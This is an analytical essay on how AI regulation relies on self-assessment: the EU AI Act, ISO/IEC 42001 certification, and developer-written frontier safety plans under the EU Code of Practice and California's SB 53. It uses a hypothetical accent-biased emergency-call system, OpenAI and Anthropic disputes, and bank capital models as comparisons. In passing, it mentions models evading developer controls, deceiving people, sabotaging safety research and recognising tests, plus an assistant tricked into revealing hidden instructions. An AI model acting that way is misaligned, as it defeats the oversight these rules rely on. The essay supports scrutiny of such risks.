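Article 15 comes closest to a direct rule on performance. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, perform consistently throughout its life, and resist errors and attacks. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metric in the instructions. The article gives no figures, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

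The provider would declare 95.5% and compare it with the dispatchers' 93%. A critic would answer that no level of accuracy is appropriate for an emergency service if one caller in ten gets worse treatment than before. Article 8 partly supports the critic, because compliance has to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. If a competitor's product gets 94% right for the same callers, the provider's 82% is hard to defend. If no competitor does better, the provider has a stronger case, at least until someone develops a benchmark that reports results by accent.

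Security is a separate problem. Marino notes that AI systems remain vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, despite a decade of research. Article 15 requires only that security solutions be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The emergency-call provider could list the attacks it tested and the defences it added, but Article 15 doesn't specify how many attacks the software must withstand.

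### Article 17: quality management

Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must cover, including testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and an accountability framework for managers and staff. A company may scale the effort to its size, but the effort must still be rigorous enough to make the AI system comply.

Our provider could satisfy most of Article 17's list by writing procedures and following them. If the procedures require a test before each release and a named manager's approval of the residual risk, the provider runs the test and the manager approves the risk. A provider would breach Article 17 if it had no procedure for dealing with bias or ignored the one it had, but the article does not set the level of risk at which the manager must refuse approval. Article 17 does require a quality management system that "ensures compliance" with the Act,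 so a breach of Article 9 or 10 may also point to a breach of Article 17, but it adds no separate limit on the hazard.

### Who checks the provider's conclusions

Annex III lists emergency calls under point 5, not under biometrics, so the provider assesses its own system through internal control. Annex VI sets out this procedure in three sentences. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

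A small change to the product could make an outside assessment necessary. If the software also inferred fear or distress from the caller's voice, it would count as emotion recognition, one of the biometric uses in point 1. Providers of systems for those uses need a notified body until harmonised standards for the requirements exist. If the software also counted as a medical device, the provider would have to follow the procedure in medical device law, which usually involves a notified body for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The July amendments confirm that the product law's procedure takes priority when both routes apply. They also add an assessment of the quality management system, with periodic audits, to the procedure for AI in regulated products.

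Under Annex VII, a notified body may examine the provider's data sets and demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. A competent assessor who asked for the results by accent would find the problem quickly, although assessors do not always ask the right questions. Under Annex VI, the provider assesses its own system, and nobody else is required to ask for those results.

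### What the harmonised standards add

Standards could narrow the provider's discretion by replacing words like "appropriate" with limits. The European Commission has requested standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. The only one published so far, EN 18286, supports Article 17 and gives no presumption that a system's data, oversight or accuracy are good enough.

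The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most for the emergency-call example. *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, reports that CEN-CENELEC published the draft for comment in May and that the German consultation closed on 11 November. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It describes how a company should set and update its criteria, identify hazards, plan tests, choose safeguards and evaluate the remaining risk. Our provider could set a criterion of "no more than 5% of calls ranked wrongly", follow each step and accept the result.

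An annex to the draft discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which should lead a conscientious provider to look separately at callers with strong accents. But the annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance without adding requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, is also still a draft. The risk management draft relies on it for some of its requirements. No harmonised standard on accuracy is in force either, so providers cannot yet look up a minimum figure for Article 15. A general standard may never contain a useful figure here, because the same percentage would hardly suit both CV sorting and emergency calls. Limits for emergency calls would more likely come from a standard written for that use.

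The hurry to finish could also leave known problems in the first editions. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its consultation went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. The first edition could therefore appear unchanged even if someone had commented that the draft let providers ignore accuracy by group. The Commission could still refuse to cite that edition in the Official Journal, or cite it with a restriction.

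Under Article 41, the Commission may also write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or do too little for fundamental rights, and it does not expect to cite a suitable one within a reasonable time. These carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission could use them to require results broken down by accent for emergency calls, and even to set a minimum for the worst-served group. That would directly fix the problem in this example, although the Commission would need to know enough about emergency dispatch to choose a sensible minimum.

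### Article 82: compliant systems that present a risk

If the software goes on sale and somebody notices the problem, a national market surveillance authority can evaluate it under Article 79. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the software, normally within 15 working days. If it finds that the software complies but is still dangerous, Article 82 applies.

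The authority must consult the national body responsible for the fundamental rights concerned, such as an equality body, and then set the company a deadline for removing the risk. The Commission reviews the measure afterwards and can propose a different one.

Article 82 lets an authority, rather than the provider, judge whether a risk is acceptable. It uses the definition of risk in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers products that could cause harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for their purpose. An authority could therefore decide that 1,800 wrongly ranked calls are too many even if the provider followed every step of Article 9. The provider would have to fix the software but could not be fined, because it had broken no rule.

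Under internal control, the authority receives no file before sale, so it can find the risk only once the software is on the market. The Act takes this arrangement from older EU product law, which has had a model clause on compliant but risky products since 2008. Most products reach the market without official permission, and authorities deal with the dangerous ones later.

In the emergency-call example, the authority might learn of the problem from a complaint or from the provider's report of a death, either of which would probably describe a single call. The software also makes 2,700 errors a year on calls from other people, so one bad ranking does not reveal a pattern. To find one, somebody would have to compare many calls by accent.

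An equality body could do this more directly. Under Article 77, it can obtain the technical documentation through the market surveillance authority and, if the documentation is insufficient, ask the authority to organise a test. If the provider was honest, the documentation already includes the 82% figure, but the equality body needs a reason to request this system's documentation out of all the others.

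Article 82 is also a poor way to repair a bad standard. When an authority finds a breach and traces it to a shortcoming in a harmonised standard, Articles 79 and 81 require the problem to go to the Commission, which can reconsider the standard. Article 82 has no matching step for a product that complied because the standard was too weak. The Commission may propose "other appropriate measures", and member states can object to a standard separately under EU standardisation law, but that process does not start automatically.

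### Paper exercise or substantive duties

The argument for calling the Act a paper exercise is that the provider controls the assessment. The provider chooses the groups, the metric, the threshold and the acceptable risk, and then decides whether it has complied. Wachter blames lobbying by technology companies and member states for the Act's weak oversight and reliance on self-certification, and she recommends third-party assessment and external audits. The emergency-call example supports her, because the provider can produce every required document, include the 82% figure and still put a CE mark on the software.

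But a provider can write a file that is incorrect. The Act requires the provider to reduce risks through design where technically feasible, mitigate discriminatory bias and achieve appropriate accuracy. These duties concern the product itself. *High-risk AI systems*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also presents them that way, stating that such systems "must perform reliably". Raposo, who objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also assumes that the demands are real.

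The second reading is legally stronger. If the provider can improve the software's results for callers with strong accents, or send their calls to a dispatcher, selling it as it stands probably breaches Articles 9 and 10. If so, the self-assessment is wrong. A stress test that got this version onto the market would have found weak checking. The most direct fix would be for the Commission to use its power under Article 43 to require an outside assessment for emergency-call systems.

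The case is harder if retraining does not help and the software cannot tell which calls it is likely to get wrong. The provider has done what is technically feasible, but its software still adds 1,100 errors a year for callers with strong accents, while preventing 2,500 overall. EU equality law might make the sale unlawful, because a practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage needs a proportionate justification. The AI Act itself does not settle whether better service for nine in ten callers can justify worse service for the rest, so the company selling the software decides until an authority steps in.

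## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does and does not attest

The emergency-call company assesses its own product under the AI Act, but it can also pay an outside certifier to audit how it manages AI. If the company passes, it gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate means that an auditor looked at a sample of evidence and concluded that the company's AI management system meets the standard. It does not mean that the software is safe, or that the auditor tested it.

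Buyers may read more into an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than it attests. BSI, the British standards body, also certifies companies, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page advertises the certificate as a credential to present in tenders. More than 100 organisations are working with BSI to get one. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that buys an AI assistant whose compliance certificates are all in order. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions in a casual conversation.

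### How the standard works

India has adopted the international text without changes, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The requirements are in seven clauses, in the same order as in ISO's standards for quality and environmental management:

- **Clause 4:** The company works out its role, its legal and business context, and the scope of its management system.
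- **Clause 5:** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6:** The company sets risk criteria, plans how to assess and treat risks, and defines a process for impact assessments.
- **Clause 7:** It provides resources, competent staff and controlled documents.
- **Clause 8:** It carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at intervals and when something significant changes.
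- **Clause 9:** It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management.
- **Clause 10:** It corrects failures and keeps improving the system.

Clause 6 matters most for a hazardous product. The company has to set criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the standard gives no limits. Under its guidance, the AI policy should take account of "the amount of risk the organization is willing to pursue or retain". The company then analyses each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the company, individuals and society, and compares the result with its own criteria.

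Next, the company chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them, such as recording where data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. None is compulsory in itself. The company checks its choices against the list and writes a Statement of Applicability, which names the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may exclude a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary, so a weak assessment can lead to a short list of controls. Finally, designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

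The impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The company must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. No clause requires the company to stop a release if the results are bad.

Many of the controls require a company to define something but don't specify what the definition must contain. The control on testing requires documented test measures and criteria for using them. The guidance in Annex B suggests setting acceptable error rates but doesn't propose any. It also lets a company name "acceptable factors" that explain why a system misses its minimum performance, such as background noise in speech recognition. The emergency-call company could argue that a strong accent is such a factor, although it should then document how it deals with the poor results.

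### The certification audit

An initial audit has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditor learns about the company and plans the rest of the audit. This visit usually takes two days, according to the certifier LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In Stage 2 the auditor uses interviews, walkthroughs and samples of evidence to check whether staff follow the system, according to the software vendor ISMS.online's *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take*. The certificate lasts three years. An auditor returns each year for a surveillance visit that takes a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

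A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (July 2025), sets rules for the certifiers. Audit length depends largely on how many people within the scope work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to count part-time AI staff by their hours. Certifiers can adjust the total for other factors, but headcount is a poor starting point for judging hazard because ten engineers could build software that ranks every emergency call in a country.

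The final draft of the ISO/IEC rules bars certifiers from acting as consultants to the companies they certify, recommending specific solutions to them, or carrying out their internal audits, even if the audit is called an "inspection". India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, includes these prohibitions in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which it uses to review certifiers' paperwork.

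The draft also requires the certifier to define what an audit team must know about the client's type of AI and the field where it is used, such as healthcare, though no single auditor needs to know all of it. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not divide accreditation by sector. An accredited certifier in India can therefore accept an emergency-call company as a client if the audit team meets competence criteria that the certifier largely wrote.

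These rules also confirm that the certificate does not certify products. A company that wants a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a product certification scheme, which has its own standards. Certifiers must have insurance or another way to cover damages, but according to a note in the draft, the liability involved "is not product liability."

### How a dangerous product can come with a valid certificate

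The easiest way is to leave the product out of the certificate's scope. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. The emergency-call company could certify the team that runs its customer-service chatbot, and the auditor would never look at the call-ranking software. The certificate has to state its scope, but an ambulance service that only sees the company's name next to "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would not know that the software was excluded. The FAQ also says that a new firm may get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that it has policies and procedures, so there may be no record of how its product performs.

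Suppose the company does include the software. It can reuse the minimal risk file it wrote for Article 9. The risk criterion is that the software makes fewer total errors than dispatchers, and the treatment plan is the warning and override button. The impact assessment truthfully records 1,100 extra errors for callers with strong accents, and a named director accepts them. The company repeats the assessment every year and files the results. The standard sets no numerical limit that an auditor who disagrees with the director could cite.

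A strict auditor could still object under several clauses:

- **Clause 6.1.1** requires criteria that help distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. A criterion based only on total errors cannot do this for a risk that falls on one group of callers.
- **Clause 6.1.2** requires a process that can give valid results and that assesses consequences for individuals. A risk assessment that never mentioned accents would fail.
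- **Clause 8.3** requires the company to verify that its risk treatment works. If dispatchers hardly ever press the override button, the company has to review the plan.
- **Clause 5.2** requires a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which include the law. If selling the software would breach Article 9 of the AI Act, the auditor could doubt that the company is acting on that commitment.
- **Clause 10.2** requires corrective action in proportion to the effects of a failure, so the company cannot leave a string of failures by its own criteria unanswered.

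Clause 8.3 is probably the most useful, because it requires evidence about results. But under it, the company returns to the risk treatment process, where managers may again accept the remaining risk. Clause 5.2 refers to real legal limits, but it requires only a commitment, and the auditor judges the management system. A strict auditor could delay the certificate and force the company to write a much better file, but an honest and persistent company could probably still get certified without improving the software for callers with strong accents.

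Better auditors could only partly fix this weakness in the standard. A buyer can respond by asking for the scope statement, the risk criteria and the impact assessment. The standard lets the company decide which outsiders see the results of an impact assessment, so it can refuse to share them, though the buyer can learn something from a refusal.

### No presumption of conformity with the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because the standard is not a harmonised standard of the kind described in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. BSI, a certifier, also states in *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability* that the standard "does not guarantee compliance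 with any single regulation".

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that existing international standards on AI risk mostly deal with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act deals with the risks a product poses to people. This description does not fully fit ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to consider consequences for individuals and society. But a company weighs those consequences by its own criteria, and it may set objectives that have little to do with them.

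The European standard EN 18286 starts from the law instead. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality also includes what customers expect. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares what Article 17 of the Act demands with what ISO/IEC 42001 provides:

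| Article 17 demands | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
| --- | --- |
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design checks, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for the process, with optional controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
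| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells services related to these standards. The last two rows of its table slightly understate what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Annex A has one control on planning how to tell users about incidents and another that lists supervisory authorities among those who may need technical documentation. But a company can exclude both controls, and neither sets out the reports to authorities that the Act requires.

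EN 18286 would make the narrow-scope trick less useful, because Article 17 requires a quality management system for every high-risk system, whichever department builds it. It would help less with generous risk criteria, because the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, still lets the provider set the level of acceptable risk. The emergency-call company would have to include its software in the quality management system, plan for incident reports and monitor the product after sale, but its director could still approve the same 82%.

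### Results of certification in other industries

A management system might make products safer even if the standard sets no limits, because a company that looks for risks tends to find some and fix them. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so the best evidence comes from older standards built the same way.

The most encouraging result is for OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from large certification companies with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

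ISO 9001 is not about safety, but it may affect safety by making work more orderly. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones in a sample of nearly 1,000 in California. Injury rates fell slightly at the certified companies, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, conflicts. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied around 3,700 US facilities and found that certification improved compliance with air pollution law. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2012) used data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and found that plants were more likely to seek certification if regulators had recently fined them, which suggests that it attracted firms with compliance problems.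 Yet regulators went on to fine certified plants about as often as similar plants without a certificate. The results may differ because US plants faced stronger enforcement, which gave them more reason to make their environmental management systems work.

The effect also depends on what a company does with the standard. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of their adoption was ceremonial, with documents that showed conformity but had little to do with daily work. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental results than those that implemented it badly, although the certificate looks the same in both cases. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann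 and Taylor, 2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China and found that they were more likely to apply the standard seriously when customers monitored them and might punish them for not doing so.

None of these studies randomly assigned companies to certification, so unmeasured differences between companies may explain part of the results. The studies are still evidence that management systems do more than produce paperwork. But I expect a smaller benefit for AI than the 20% for workplace injuries, because employers pay for many of those injuries through insurance and lost work. The emergency-call company pays little when an ambulance reaches the wrong caller first, unless somebody traces the delay to its software.

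### The Ali Enterprises fire

Average effects are also a poor guide to the worst case. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions, based on an audit by a local subcontractor.

Survivors described barred windows and locked exits. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire after the owners failed to pay extortion money. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. No audit could have been expected to prevent arson, but the state of the exits affected how many people escaped, and a 2018 reconstruction by the research group Forensic Architecture found that better fire safety measures would have saved lives.

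The case differs from the emergency-call example. SA8000 combines a management system with direct requirements, including a safe workplace, and a factory that traps its workers in a fire does not meet them. Ali Enterprises therefore did not comply and should not have been certified, so the failure lay in the audit. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable requirement for a safe product, so even a careful auditor has less to enforce. The hazard in the emergency-call example is also harder to see. An auditor can find a locked exit by walking through the building, but has to ask for the right breakdown of the test results to find a gap between 97% and 82%.

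## Frontier models judged by safety plans their developers write

In the EU and California, developers of the most capable general-purpose models write their own safety plans, and regulators check whether the developers follow them. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, checks a company against a standard that other people wrote. The EU and California differ from each other in how they treat a weak plan.

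### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, mostly those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It requires providers to test these models and reduce the risks, but it does not specify which tests to use or how much risk is too much.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Under Article 55 (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), a developer that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

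Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", in the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The framework must include:

- tiers of risk, defined by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached
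- the safeguards that the developer expects to need at each tier
- a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far
- the people responsible for each risk, and a process for updating the framework

The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market.

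The AI Office reads these documents but does not approve them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model, order a recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025) and impose fines. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission can penalise a signatory only for breaching the Act. But a signatory that ignores its own framework loses its main evidence that it has met Article 55.

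A developer that follows its own plan can also breach the Act if the plan is weak. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code often calls for measures that are "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Commission can therefore object to the plan itself, but it would have to show that the developer's idea of acceptable risk was unreasonable, and the field has few agreed limits.

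### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It kept the requirement to publish a safety plan from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, but dropped the general duty to take reasonable care. Its full duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, security and incident response. The law does not set the thresholds or require the safeguards to be adequate. A developer can change its plan at any time but must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

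A developer breaches SB 53 if it fails to publish a plan, fails to follow it, or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

| | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the plan | The AI Office | The public, with redactions |
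| Approval before release | None | None |
| Who can reject a weak plan | The Commission, afterwards | Nobody |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer's plan accepts cyber risk until its model can break into a well-defended company network in half of all attempts. A new model succeeds in 40%, so the developer releases it without extra safeguards. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6^5) of getting in. The developer has complied with SB 53 as long as it reported all this honestly. Under the Code, the Commission could object that the threshold has no safety margin, but by then attackers might already be using the model.

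### Use inside the company

Developers often use their strongest models internally before release, to write code and help with research. A model that evades oversight could do damage during this internal use, even if it is never released.

SB 53 requires the developer's plan to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's controls. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries.

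EU law is less clear because most of its duties apply only once a model is placed on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a product of its own. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. But a developer could still argue that a model no outsider uses, even through a product, was never placed on the market.

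The Code partly closes this gap by asking signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, and the Act requires developers to notify the Commission when they know a model will cross the compute threshold. But the detailed model report is due only at release, so if a company keeps a model entirely in-house, its staff can use it for months before then. This matters more now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

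### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own safety plan. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the plan required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

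*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the plan's wording "ambiguous" and said the plan required the safeguards only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this autonomy. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

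The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have interpreted the clause correctly, but it also wrote the clause and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Adding a similar rule to SB 53 would give developers a reason to write clearly, but it would also encourage them to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law already requires little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

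### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A disagreement over Anthropic was also about honest communication. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they otherwise would, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the difference. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

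METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version could not have known how close this was to two. The statement was true of the central estimate but misleading about the uncertainty.

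METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

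Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to enforce such a threshold. METR's best guess for October was a factor of about two, but 1.3 or three would not have surprised its researchers. Brinsa reports that one analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and that changing an assumption about task difficulty moved the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. In a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. With ranges this wide, a regulator would have trouble proving that in court.

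Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of the risk report, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access to models and computing credits, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

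Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. According to Zinner, Anthropic instead plans under the policy to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and test models more systematically for misalignment. In the policy, Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone.

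SB 53 may not apply to these promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and describes its older policy as voluntary. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still cover the August report, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Any developer can divide its commitments this way, putting the demanding ones in a voluntary policy and the modest ones in the plan that the state can enforce.

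### Benchmarks and the risks the Code names

A developer also needs tests that can show when a model has reached a threshold. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether common public benchmarks could do this. They reviewed the documents of five leading developers, selected six benchmarks with 194,955 questions, and had a language model sort the questions by the capabilities and tendencies the Code lists. They compared its labels with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

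On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The 115,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, seem to include nearly 100,000 practice questions that don't count towards a model's score. BBQ, a benchmark written to test social bias, supplies 30% of all the questions, yet bias and all the remaining risks together account for only about 7% of the relevant ones. The language model must have put many of BBQ's questions under another heading or left them out. Prandi and colleagues also excluded coding tests, which are somewhat relevant to cyberattacks and automated AI research.

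The zeros are more convincing, since nobody designed these six benchmarks to test for loss of control. They still do not show that developers leave those risks untested, because developers also run their own specialised tests. But these tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further progress. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a reassuring score harder to trust.

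### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking regulators have let firms measure their own risk for almost twenty years. A bank has to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on its owners before its depositors. Under the standard approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating requires capital worth 8% of the loan. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks another option. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default with its own model and put the result into a fixed formula:

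K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × M

K is the capital required as a share of the loan. PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, M adjusts for the length of the loan, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, then subtracts the average loss, which the bank should cover from interest.

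For a €1 million loan over two and a half years, with an LGD of 45%, the formula gives:

| Reported probability of default | Capital required |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5% | €84,500 |
| 1.0% | €73,900 |
| 0.5% | €55,700 |

A bank that reports 0.5% when the true figure is 1% therefore cuts its capital requirement by a quarter.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan data to test whether banks did this. Banks moved loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so the researchers could compare loans under both approaches at the same bank in the same year.

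Banks reported lower probabilities of default for loans under the new approach, but those loans defaulted more often. An earlier version of the paper put the gap between reported and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

Honest mistakes could explain part of the gap, especially because the sample includes a financial crisis. But banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests their loan officers knew about the risk that their regulatory models left out. This evidence comes from one country, although other countries gave banks the same incentive.

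Regulators responded by inspecting the models and setting a floor on their results. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank examined internal models at 65 banks. Its corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the 8% minimum, that means €22 billion more capital. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, also decided in 2017 that a bank's own models may not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard approach gives. The EU is phasing in this floor until 2030, so its full effect is not yet known. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if no inspector finds the error.

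### The case for self-written plans

The best argument for letting developers write their own plans is that AI changes faster than legislators can write tests. If the EU had fixed a list of tests in 2024, models would probably have saturated many of them by now, as they have saturated Anthropic's. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders cannot discover. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because this one revealed alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

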